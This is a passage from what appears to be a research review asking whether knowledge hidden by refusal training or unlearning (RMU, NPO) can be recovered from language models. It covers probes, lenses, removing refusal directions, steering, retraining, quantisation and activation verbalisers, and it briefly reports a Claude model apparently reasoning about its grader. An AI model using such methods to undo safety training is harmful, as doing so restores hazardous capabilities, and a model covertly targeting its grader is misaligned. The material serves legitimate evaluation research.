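The criticism applies less well to *Inside-Out*. Moving a cutoff can't change which of two answers has the higher score, so a badly placed cutoff can't have caused a gap in $K$. Gekhman and colleagues also compared the probe with a self-check, which is much like the baseline that Villuri and colleagues recommend because it compares the logits of two possible verdicts. The probe beat the self-check every time. The tasks also differ, since a logic problem contains everything the model needs to solve it, whereas the name of an author's spouse has to come from the weights.

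A second finding by Villuri and colleagues is more awkward for *Inside-Out*. When they asked models to write out conclusions in their own words, a classifier that used only ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, did at least as well as probes on the activations. With careful labels for a model of 4 billion weights, the text features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output probabilities, not with a text-only classifier. They trained it on right answers from the model's ordinary replies and wrong answers sampled with much more randomness, so the wrong ones may well have looked messier. The right answers they added came from a database and were tidy. A probe that favoured tidy names would score better as a result, though that wouldn't help it with the Volvo question, where "BMW Group" is as tidy as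 "Volvo Buses".

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a similar gap. Linear probes trained to predict the right option were more accurate than the models' own answers on every benchmark and in both model families. The literature review in *LUMOS* (2026) calls this pattern an "expression gap" and criticizes such studies for rarely checking what was in the model's training data. Without that check, it is hard to say whether a probe has recovered something the model learned but couldn't express, or made a good guess from the activations.

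### Answers that models refuse to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman provide the most direct test for refused questions. They tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B on four kinds of entity: 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. For each kind, they chose about a dozen numerical attributes that a chat model might decline to estimate, such as a country's corruption level or the share of women in an occupation.

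The probes learned to predict the number a model gave under a jailbreak from the model's activations on a neutral sentence naming the entity. The test entities were left out of training. For example, if the model declined to estimate how many hours people in Portugal work, the probe would have to predict the model's jailbroken estimate from a sentence that only mentioned Portugal.

They measured success with the Pearson correlation between the probe's predictions and the numbers from the jailbreaks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For Gemma-2-9B, the correlations were around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 0.7 means about half and 0.9 about four fifths. Correlations were clearly lower for the two smaller models, although many were still around 0.6. Probes worked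 best for countries and much less well for political leaders and invented people.

The models' average refusal rate in the experiment was 63%, but it varied widely. Gemma-2-9B refused every question about substance abuse in an occupation and none about an occupation's yearly income. Gemma-2-2B refused to state a country's population 83% of the time, though that fact is hardly dangerous. The choice of questions allowed for refusals caused by uncertainty as well as by harmfulness. An average over all the attributes therefore mixes numbers the model was withholding, numbers it would have given to anyone, and numbers it may not have known.

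A second experiment tested whether refusal training had moved or destroyed the information. Each of the three chat models has a base version, the model after pretraining only, which answers such questions without a jailbreak. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the base model's activations and answers, then applied them unchanged to the chat model's activations. For many attributes, especially those of countries, these probes predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. The base-model probes often failed for political leaders and invented people, where the original probes had also been weak.

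A probe from the base model would be useless on the chat model if later training had rearranged the activations, so this result is good evidence that the training left much of the relevant structure in place. It also removes part of the worry about jailbreaks, since the probe's labels came from a model that answered freely. But where a developer publishes the base model, as these developers did, anyone who wants its answers can ask it directly.

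The third experiment looked for signs that the models use the information. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked each model to compare pairs of entities, such as which of two countries has more income inequality, for 15,000 random pairs per attribute. They turned the choices into a score for each entity with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from match results:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

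If Chile has a score of 2 and Peru a score of 1, the model should choose Chile about 73% of the time. The rank correlation between the scores and the probe's predictions was above 0.7 for two attributes of occupations in Gemma-2-9B, and agreement was stronger on average for countries.

Shrivastava and Holtzman interpret this as a sign that the models actively use the withheld information, but the evidence for that is weaker than for the other two results. The models usually refused the comparisons too, so the researchers again needed a jailbreak. The probe was trained on one set of jailbroken answers and the ranking was built from another, so their agreement shows that the jailbroken answers are consistent with each other. Showing that the models rely on the information would require changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the models' choices changed, which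 the study did not attempt.

### What the probe was predicting

The correlations all measure agreement with what a model says under a jailbreak, which may be false. Shrivastava and Holtzman claim no ground truth for their attributes, and several, such as the average IQ of an occupation or the attractiveness of a country's people, probably have no correct value. The study can therefore show that a model's withheld opinions, some of them stereotypes, leave traces in its activations, but not that withheld facts do. Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive subjects provide a fairer test for facts, because the true answers are public.

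The answers are also all single numbers, as a linear probe requires, but few people would regard a number as the main danger in a refused reply. And a correlation across entities can come from something much broader than the attribute being probed. Rich countries tend to have longer life expectancy, lower infant mortality and less corruption, so a probe that had found only national wealth could predict all three quite well.

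### Stored or assembled?

One explanation of the results is that the model stores the answer, represents it in its activations whenever the entity is mentioned, and suppresses it when someone asks for it. Another is that the model has no stored answer and constructs one only when it complies, using related knowledge such as a country's wealth and climate. In that case, the probe learns to combine the same information.

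A linear probe has trouble distinguishing an answer the model already represents from one the probe computes from other values in the activations. As a made-up, harmless example, suppose a model's activations for each country contain two values, rainfall and warmth. When a user asks how green a country's countryside is, the model doubles the rainfall and adds the warmth. Ireland (4,1) gets 9, Spain (1,3) gets 5 and Egypt (0,4) gets 4. A linear probe trained on these three answers will find the weights (2,1). Given the activations for Finland (3,0) from a neutral sentence, it predicts 6, which is what the model would say if asked. But the model had not computed a greenness score when it read that sentence. The probe computed the score from the rainfall and the warmth.

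The weak results for invented people fit both accounts. The model can't have stored facts about people who don't exist, and a name alone gives it little to base an estimate on.

Shrivastava and Holtzman compared probes trained on activations from the jailbreak prompts, which ask for the attribute, with probes trained on activations from the neutral sentence. Asking the question should add little if the model retrieves the answer as soon as it reads the entity's name, but much more if it assembles the answer on request. For one jailbreak, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. For the other, the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. They describe the improvements as surprisingly small and tentatively conclude that jailbreaks bring out beliefs the models already have. The consistent rise for the first jailbreak isn't negligible, though, and they acknowledge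 that the models may be making up answers to suit the particular jailbreak.

A more informative test would try to predict the refused attribute from answers the model does give about the same entity. If its answers about an occupation's income and typical education predicted the refused number as well as the activations did, there would be no reason to think the activations held the number itself.

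This distinction hardly matters to someone who wants a single number, because they get the same estimate either way, but it matters a great deal for longer answers. Suppose developers had trained a model to refuse to explain how to make a soufflé. While reading the request, the model might well represent eggs, ovens and the risk of collapse. However, it computes new activations for every token it writes. Activations can carry some information about later words, but it would be surprising if they contained a whole recipe, with its quantities and order of steps, when the model began to decline. The model would instead have the ability, stored in its weights, to write each step given the steps so far.

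A model probably assembles something like a procedure as it writes its answer, rather than storing it whole, so a probe on the activations of a refused request would recover fragments at most. Research on how models refuse is more useful than probes for particular facts for learning whether refusal training damages the model's ability to assemble the procedure.

### Refusal and the recognition of harm

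*Minionese* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. Removing that direction suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. A replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) only partly suppressed refusals of harmful requests, which fell from 68% to 20%.

Such results fit the view that refusal training blocks a model's answers without removing the underlying capabilities. But a lower refusal rate alone doesn't show that those capabilities remain, because a model that stops refusing may still give a wrong answer.

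The single-direction account of refusal is a simplification. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), also summarised in *Minionese*, found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) extracted separate directions for eleven categories of refused request in two models. Steering along any of them produced refusals about equally well, and the directions differed mainly in the style of the refusal. This fits the view that refusal is general and doesn't depend much on what the model knows about a particular subject.

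Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues found in *Who's asking?* (2024) that harmful content can remain in a chat model's earlier layers when its reply is safe. However, they counted a reply as harmful even if it only started to answer or seemed willing to, whether or not it was correct.

More recent work distinguishes recognising that a request is harmful from declining it, which earlier research tended to treat as one thing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It compared activations at two places in the prompt, using cases where a model had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations for the accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the first place, but those for other accepted requests at the second. The models seemed to represent the harm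 first and determine whether to refuse at a later step.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering. They took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "no". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "yes", but steering along the refusal direction did not, which suggests that the refusal direction does not represent harm. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector for unsafe requests that did as well as a dedicated safety model.

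Several papers from 2026 support the separation, with qualifications. *HARC* (2026) reports that, in five model families, the two directions are closely linked in some layers and well apart in others. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied longer conversations and found the two only "partially distinct", with harmfulness easier to detect.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the most careful of these results, from a panel of four models. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, harmful and harmless requests lay about five standard deviations apart along the direction for harm. That direction was nearly at right angles to the one for refusal (cosine 0.16). Refusal appeared to depend specifically on harm in two of the four models and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

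The steering results in the same paper were less consistent. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. When the Llama experiment was repeated with a vector of matched length and a random vector for comparison, the harm direction reversed none, so the evidence for the causal claim comes from the Qwen model.

None of this shows that a model represents the answer to a question it refuses. Recognising a request as harmful takes some understanding of its subject, but a model could have that without knowing the answer, just as a librarian can tell that a question belongs to organic chemistry without being able to answer it. Even a probe that detects harm with near-perfect accuracy has learned only about the question. The separation does support the view that refusal is a fairly distinct step, which developers can add without disturbing the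 model's understanding of what the user asked. Probes also transfer from base models to chat models, which supports the same view.

### Weapons-related facts

A limited search found no study that trained probes on weapons-related facts that a model refuses to give. Researchers have tried probes on weapons-related questions in unlearned models, but unlearning is a different intervention. The closest evidence on refused knowledge is Shrivastava and Holtzman's work on numerical estimates, in models with at most 9 billion weights.

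How far the *Inside-Out* result carries over to refusing models depends on the form of the question. The probe in that paper picked the right option from a supplied list, and nothing in the research on refusal suggests that refusal training would make this much harder. If the original model knew the answers, a probe on the refusing model would probably score well above chance on a multiple-choice test like WMDP. That would help an evaluator, who has the answer key and wants to know whether refusal is hiding a capability, but it would be of little use to someone without the key.

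The forecast for written explanations is less certain, because probes don't produce them and studies of refusal mostly measure whether a model complies. A study could settle the question for harmless material by training a model to refuse questions with known answers, then comparing what can be read from its activations with what it says when it answers. The study would also need a control model that never learned those facts.

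## Can knowledge a model was trained to forget be recovered from its activations?

Refusal training changes what a model writes but seems to leave most of the earlier computation unchanged. Some unlearning methods also train the model's outputs, while others train its activations. This difference largely determines whether anyone can still read the forgotten knowledge with a lens.

In 2023, Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal reported that after an editing method had removed a single fact from a model's answers, they could sometimes still read it from the model's middle layers. This showed a weakness of methods that work only on outputs. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced the following year, acts on the activations themselves.

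### RMU's two-part loss

RMU needs two collections of text: a forget set on the forbidden subject, and a retain set that stands for everything the model should go on knowing. For the biology part of WMDP, the forget set consists of the papers from which the test questions came. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{forget}}\left\|h(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{retain}}\left\|h(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2$$

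Here $h(x)$ is the model's activations on a text $x$ at one chosen layer, and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ is a random vector of length one, and $c$ scales it up. The first term measures how far the activations on forbidden text are from $c\,u$, so training pushes them all towards the same meaningless point. The second term measures how far the activations on other text have drifted from their original values, so training keeps them close to those values, and $\alpha$ sets how strictly.

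The invented model from the earlier lens example can also illustrate RMU if its residual stream gets a third number that is zero on ordinary text. Its word vectors become Paris (1, 1, 0), Rome (1, 0, 0.8) and Lyon (0, 1, 0.3). Suppose a developer wants the model to forget France. The prompt "The capital of France is" gives the stream (1, 2, 0), and a question about the city where the Rhône meets the Saône gives (−1, 2, 0). A lens correctly reads "Paris" from the first and "Lyon" from the second.

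Let the target $c\,u$ be (0, 0, 10). The squared distance from (1, 2, 0) to the target is 1 + 4 + 100 = 105, and training can remove 100 of that by raising the third number to 10. The stream is then (1, 2, 10), and the lens gives "Rome" a probability of 98%. For the river question, the stream is (−1, 2, 10) and the lens gives "Rome" 88%. "Rome" is now the top word for both questions because the third number outweighs the other two. A model that picked the same letter for every question on a four-option test would be right about a quarter of the time, which is where models score after RMU.

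In this example the 1 and the 2 remain beneath the noise. They account for only 5 of the original 105 units of loss, so erasing them would reduce the loss very little. Real activations have thousands of numbers and may not behave this neatly, but there is another reason to doubt that RMU erases much. To save memory, Li and colleagues update only some of the weights in a few layers, and Dang and colleagues do the same. Most of the weights that could hold the model's facts therefore never change.

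Dang and colleagues also tested whether the vector needs to stay fixed during training. Their variant of RMU adds a vector to the original activations instead of replacing them. When they used one random vector throughout training, Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, and its activations on forbidden text had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the original ones. When they drew a new vector at every step, the vectors' effects cancelled out. The score was still 53.1% and the similarity was 0.98.

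The vector doesn't have to be random. A vector representing truthfulness lowered the same model's score to 28.2%, compared with 25.6% for a random vector in that experiment, and it also improved the model's score on a test of truthful answers. A vector built from refusals made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless request in a test set, while the original model refused 3.8%. So after this kind of unlearning, the most prominent feature of the activations on a forbidden subject is the vector the developer chose.

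### What a lens finds afterwards

Researchers test whether a model has forgotten something by trying to recover the knowledge, because they can't tell by inspecting the changed weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that the weights are no easier to interpret after RMU than before. Łucki and colleagues made several attempts to recover hazardous biology knowledge from three versions of Zephyr-7B that withhold it. One was a published version unlearned with RMU, and they trained the other two themselves, one to refuse and one with NPO.

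NPO (negative preference optimisation) works on outputs. It lowers the probability of each unwanted answer relative to the original model. If $r$ is the new probability divided by the original one, the loss that Dang and colleagues give for it simplifies to

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls from 1.39 when $r$ is 1 to 0.19 when $r$ is 0.1, and then flattens out towards zero, so training stops pushing once an answer has become improbable. An older method called gradient ascent simply drives the log-probability down. That has no lower limit, and the training can wreck the model.

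The table shows the scores Łucki and colleagues report on the WMDP biology questions. The last row gives each model's ordinary score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After changing activations | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
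| After brief retraining | – | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

The team applied the lens to multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the four option letters at each layer. For the model that refuses, this recovered more than half of the lost score. (Their table gives 48.2%, while their text gives 56%.) Refusal training had lowered the right letter's probability at the output but left much of the information readable at intermediate layers, as in the 2023 editing research. The lens recovered less from the NPO model.

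The lens recovered almost no knowledge from the RMU model. Even at its best layer, it scored only 1.9 points above the model's ordinary answers. With 1,273 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so picking the highest of many layers could alone produce a gain of that size. Łucki and colleagues note that this agrees with Li and colleagues' own tests, in which probes also failed to recover the knowledge from RMU models. Other unlearning methods do less well. In a 2024 study by Lynch and colleagues, described in the same paper, probes extracted knowledge from unlearned models at rates comparable to those for the original models.

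The failure of probes is more informative than the failure of the lens. In the invented model, a probe trained on a few labelled questions about France could learn to ignore the third number and read the first two. If RMU only added constant noise to finished answers, real probes should be able to do the same. More likely, the model hasn't yet computed the answer at the layer where RMU adds the noise. Later layers would normally look it up, but they can't do so once the noise has scrambled the question. In that case, the fact is still in the weights but never reaches the activations, so no tool can read it there.

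Dang and colleagues ran the lens on every layer of their own models. It recovered no knowledge at any layer from models unlearned by adding a vector, whether random or meaningful. It did recover knowledge from the middle layers of models unlearned by a different method, which deletes a meaningful direction from the activations on forbidden text. This isn't surprising, because those models had unlearned less. Without the lens, they still scored between 38.8% and 48.3% on biology, compared with 26% to 30% for the models with an added vector. The lens seems to fail when unlearning thoroughly removes knowledge from the activations, which tells us little about what remains in the weights.

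### Changing the activations instead

Protective training had shifted each model's activations in certain directions, and Łucki and colleagues then removed those directions while the model ran. This raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 64.7%, about the same as the original model's 64.4%. The refusing model recovered slightly less than two thirds of its lost score, and the NPO model slightly less than half. Other techniques, including one that changed only the prompt, also recovered part of the lost score in all three models.

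The RMU result is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. Removing a direction only takes information out of the residual stream, and the procedure removed the same directions for every question, so it could not have supplied the answers to 1,273 questions. The RMU model scored 57.1% on MMLU before the removal and 57.3% after, so the procedure hadn't made it better at multiple-choice tests in general.

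The result's implications for misuse are less clear, because the team found the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, and anyone who has the original has no need to repair the unlearned copy. However, they also describe a version of the method that works without the original, and they propose that someone could approximate the original by retraining. The experiment is best understood as an unusually clear test of whether RMU deletes knowledge.

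Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in NPO's better resistance and suggest that future methods build on NPO. But NPO also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by six points, and removing the directions lowered it by about six more. A damaged model would score lower on biology even if it retained every fact, so part of the apparent forgetting may reflect that damage.

The same intervention, removing the directions, worked on all four added-vector models that Dang and colleagues tested, whether the added vector was random or stood for truthfulness, sentiment or refusal. It brought the unlearned models' biology scores back to between 62.5% and 63.8%, compared with 63.9% for the original model. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their unlearning methods may mask the knowledge rather than erase it from the weights.

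An independent replication from 2026, a short project by a single researcher, tested the idea on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 73.2% on biology. Removing a direction associated with the forbidden subject raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, closing 57% of the gap to the original. It closed 61% of the gap for ILU-RMU, a variant meant to withstand later retraining, and 19% for a method that trains the model towards answering "I don't know". Removing matched and random control directions had little effect, so the recovery depended on the particular direction. The recovery was less complete than on Zephyr-7B, but the procedure wasn't identical.

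The replication also tested whether unlearning is a form of refusal. Łucki and colleagues had argued that the two are alike because the same kinds of technique undo both. If a model hides its knowledge by refusing, removing the direction that controls refusal should bring the knowledge back. Only the ILU-RMU version allowed a clean test. Removing its refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score didn't improve. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. In that model, at least, unlearning and refusal work separately.

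For the other five versions, the researcher couldn't find a direction that cleanly controlled refusal, or the model was too broken to measure. One had stopped refusing harmful requests before any intervention, although the original model had refused 98% of them. Refusal training and unlearning may both leave the knowledge in place, but they hide it in different ways, and unlearning can weaken refusal as a side effect.

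### Steering on harmless material

WMDP scores don't measure whether a model could write the answer out. In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) tested written answers on harmless subjects. Their main test used a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 62 short questions that the original model answered easily, such as who Harry's best male friend is.

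For each question, they made copies with the names and places swapped for ordinary ones, so Harry might become another boy at another school. They subtracted the average activations on these copies from the activations on the real question. The difference should represent what is specific to Harry Potter, and they added it back as the model began its answer. They computed these vectors from the questions alone, so the vectors couldn't have supplied an answer such as "Ron".

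They also had a way to choose between answers without knowing which was right. They sampled 2,000 answers to each question, counted how often each word appeared, and scored each answer by the frequency of its most common word. If the model tends to give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, the right answers will get high scores. The AUC (the same measure as AUROC) shows how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

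The original model reached 0.98, the unlearned model 0.75 and the unlearned model with steering 0.92. Even without steering, then, the unlearned model leaked knowledge it was trained to forget to a user who sampled thousands of replies. Steering closed about three quarters of the gap between the unlearned and original models, although it made the right answer slightly less frequent for a few questions.

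The method failed on narrower knowledge. The team tested it on 40 questions about two fictitious authors from TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model invented biographies and then make it unlearn some of them. For nearly every question, steering left the frequency of correct answers unchanged or lowered it. The team also tried 20 facts, such as a person's nationality, that an editing method called ROME had overwritten with false ones. Steering made the false answer less likely and spread the model's probability over many words, but didn't restore the true answer. When the correct country was among the likely words, the team attributed this to the person's name, which hinted at the country.

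Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to how broadly the training data covers each subject. A model learns about Harry Potter from books, scripts, articles and fan discussions, and it can get from Harry to Ron through their school, their adventures or their dialogue. Making the model forget means cutting the links between many concepts, and pushing it towards the general subject can restore them. But an invented author's birthplace may depend on one sentence in the training data. Once that link is cut, pushing the model towards the author doesn't help, because it has no other route to the fact.

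This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of breadth. The three tests used different unlearning methods on different models, and the models in the two failed tests were much smaller than Llama-2. ROME also replaces a fact, while the other methods suppress one. A fairer test would apply one unlearning method to one model and vary only how much the training data said about each subject.

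The recovery of RMU models fits the explanation, since WMDP's subjects are whole fields with a large literature. If Seyitoğlu and colleagues are right, steering should bring back the general outline of a field more readily than a detail that appeared in one paper. None of these studies tested this for hazardous subjects, and a four-option multiple-choice test would be a poor way to do it.

### Retraining and relearning

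Li and colleagues found that training an RMU model on the whole forget set restores its score on the test questions. This is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the forget set consists of the papers the questions are based on, and the model may have learned the facts again.

When Łucki and colleagues cut the retraining material to a handful of documents, the RMU model's accuracy still rose to 62.4%. That is a gain of about 410 correct answers, far more than it could have learned from so few documents. They say the knowledge returns at a "disproportionately fast rate". They also cite a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which models retrained on some of the forgotten facts recovered others that weren't directly related.

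The team then retrained the models on a few texts from the retain set, which is built to exclude the forbidden material. The RMU model reached 61.6%, the refusing model 57.0% and the NPO model 52.7%, and they lost less than two points in general knowledge. Łucki and colleagues call these texts unrelated, which may be too strong, because the retain set consists of general biology. Dang and colleagues label the same kind of text "forget-relevant". When they retrained their own models on Wikipedia articles, the forgotten knowledge didn't come back.

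Other results suggest that the subject of the retraining text matters less than this implies. In the Llama-3 replication, the researcher retrained each version on primary-school maths problems. The RMU version's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original's 73.2%, while its general knowledge score fell by about three points. Maths problems can't teach biology, so this is better evidence that the knowledge was still in the model than recovery after retraining on biology papers would be. It's not clear why retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't work as well, though the models and the training details differed.

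Dang and colleagues found something similar after unlearning biology and cybersecurity in a single training run. Retraining the random-vector version on cybersecurity documents raised its biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%. The documents contained none of the biology, so the retraining must have undone a change that was hiding knowledge of both subjects.

However, a rise in the score isn't always a sign of recovered knowledge, and it can be misleading without a general knowledge test for comparison. One of the six Llama-3 versions gained 27.7 points on biology after retraining on maths problems, but its general knowledge score also rose by 29.8 points, from 24.9%. The unlearning had broken the whole model, and the retraining repaired it.

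Resistance to retraining isn't a reliable sign of erasure either. When Dang and colleagues used the truthfulness vector, brief retraining left the biology score at 25.3%, which looks like real forgetting. But removing the directions from the same model restored the score to 62.8%. The retraining also lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than seven points, so it may simply have damaged the model.

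### Compression to four bits

People who run open models on their own computers often compress them first by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, so that it takes only 4 bits to store. Rounding can't add facts, so if a forgotten subject comes back after compression, it must still have been in the model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) says that Zhang and colleagues reported this effect at a 2025 conference, with up to 83% recovery.

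Rounding a model's weights to a limited set of allowed values can undo unlearning, and Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes each weight. Unlearning by gradient ascent spreads its effect over all eight billion weights of a model like Llama-3.1-8B, and they calculate that each one moves by at most about 0.000002. The gap between neighbouring allowed values is about 0.0008, nearly 400 times as large. For example, if the neighbouring allowed values were 0.10 and 0.20, a weight of 0.137 would round to 0.10, and would still round to 0.10 if unlearning moved it to 0.138.

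Their measurements show a much smaller effect. Gradient ascent lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's biology score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and compressing the model by rounding its weights raised it to 31.0%. Erasing every change would have returned the score to about 76%, but rounding recovered only a tenth of the loss. This may be because some weights start very close to a boundary between two allowed values. A tiny change pushes roughly one in 400 weights across a boundary, and each of those moves by a full step, so on average the change survives.

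The other results are uneven. On the same questions, a version of gradient ascent limited to a few layers gained 2.7 points on Llama and lost 1.3 on Qwen-3-8B. Sadhu and colleagues report gains of six to seven points in every gradient-based method, but their table doesn't support this. The largest gains, of 11 and 13 points, came from methods related to NPO on the cybersecurity questions with Qwen, although by their explanation such methods should survive compression. The gradient-ascent model was also barely working, scoring 23.5% on general knowledge, down from 60.3% before unlearning.

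The rounding experiments didn't include RMU. The paper mentions RMU as a related method but wrongly says it leaves the weights alone, when it trains some of them. RMU concentrates its changes in a few layers, so by the paper's own reasoning it should lose less of its effect to rounding than gradient ascent does, but that is a guess no one has tested. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes further variants, including one that scales the random target to the size of the activations, and rounding might affect these differently too.

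### Is a recovered score recovered knowledge?

None of the WMDP scores above required a model to write a sentence. The Llama-3 replication is useful because the researcher also had the models write out their reasoning and checked whether it supported the option they chose.

The check covered questions whose answers changed after the intervention on activations. For the RMU version, 40% of the new answers came with sound reasoning. In another 23%, the model picked the right option but its explanation didn't support it, and in the remaining 37%, the explanation contradicted the choice or made no sense. The figures for ILU-RMU were 47%, 10% and 43%, in the same order. The original model contradicted itself about 7% of the time.

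Taken at face value, this would shrink the RMU version's gain from about 26 points to roughly 10. But the researcher also looked at questions that the unlearned model had answered correctly all along, and only 63% of those answers had sound reasoning. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearning rather than the intervention. The samples were small, so the percentages are rough.

Łucki and colleagues noticed something similar with RMU models, which produce gibberish when they detect a forbidden subject. Some of the techniques they tested made the model respond normally again, but its answers to WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident. The techniques that recovered the highest scores didn't always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation.

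A model may still have the knowledge even if its explanations are bad. An evaluator can use its multiple-choice answers to check whether the weights still hold any of it. A rise in accuracy from 28% to 54% over more than a thousand questions is far too large to be luck, and if general ability stays level and the intervention adds no information, the model must have had some of the answers already. Multiple-choice answers are a poor guide for someone who needs a correct explanation, because that person can't tell a sound paragraph from a confused one.

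In the replication, the NPO version's score rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, closing a larger share of the gap than any of the other five versions. But its written answers were incoherent on every subject, both before and after the intervention.

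## Can a second model put withheld knowledge into words?

Researchers have also trained a second language model, called an activation verbaliser, to take the first model's activations as input and describe them, or answer questions about them, in ordinary English. This is more convenient than using probes, lenses or steering. An evaluator could ask it what a refusing model's activations contain and get a sentence back, without any labelled examples.

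The second model has its own knowledge, so if it writes "Canberra", the word may have come from either the activations or that knowledge.

### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) copied the model they wanted to study, which they call the target. They then tuned the copy, the oracle, by training a small set of additional weights.

To question the subject, a user runs it on a prompt and saves its activations from a middle layer. The user then writes a prompt for the oracle with a row of placeholder tokens, one for each saved activation, followed by a question. While the oracle processes this prompt, software adds the saved activations to its residual stream at the placeholders, just after its second layer:

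$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's stream at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the subject's activation, and the double bars mean a vector's length. If the oracle's stream is (3, 4), with length 5, and the subject's activation is (0, 20), the software adds (0, 5) to get (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of each activation but not its size. This is steering, with the subject's activations as the steering vectors.

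The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions the subject received at the start of a conversation, such as what tone to use. Some are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. Anyone can produce unlimited examples of this third kind from ordinary text. For a subject with 8 billion weights, training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics chip.

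Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on activations from the original subject only, then tested it on activations from versions of the subject that had received further training.

### Natural language autoencoders

The user of an oracle has to know what to ask, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the two parts of an NLA. The describer is a copy of the subject model that receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short fragments of text. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from, that tries to rebuild the activation from those fragments.

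Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ is close to the real one. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many activations, and $\bar h$ is the mean activation. If always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

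This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so developers do two things to keep it in English. Before the joint training, they train both parts on a Claude model's summaries of the text that led up to each activation, so the describer first learns to summarise text. During the joint training, they penalise the describer for drifting from that style.

Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers using NLAs during Claude Opus 4.8's training found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned one.

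### Recovering a secret word

Researchers usually test a verbaliser on a model tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each with its own word. They prompted each version to reveal its word, which it didn't do, and passed the activations to the oracle with one direct question. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that works on a model's internals, a version of the logit lens.

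Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran a larger version of the game on four oracles, with 6,000 trials each. They scored both the oracle's written answer and the word it gave the highest probability among the 20 possible words.

| Subject | Written answer | Choice from the 20 words |
|---|---|---|
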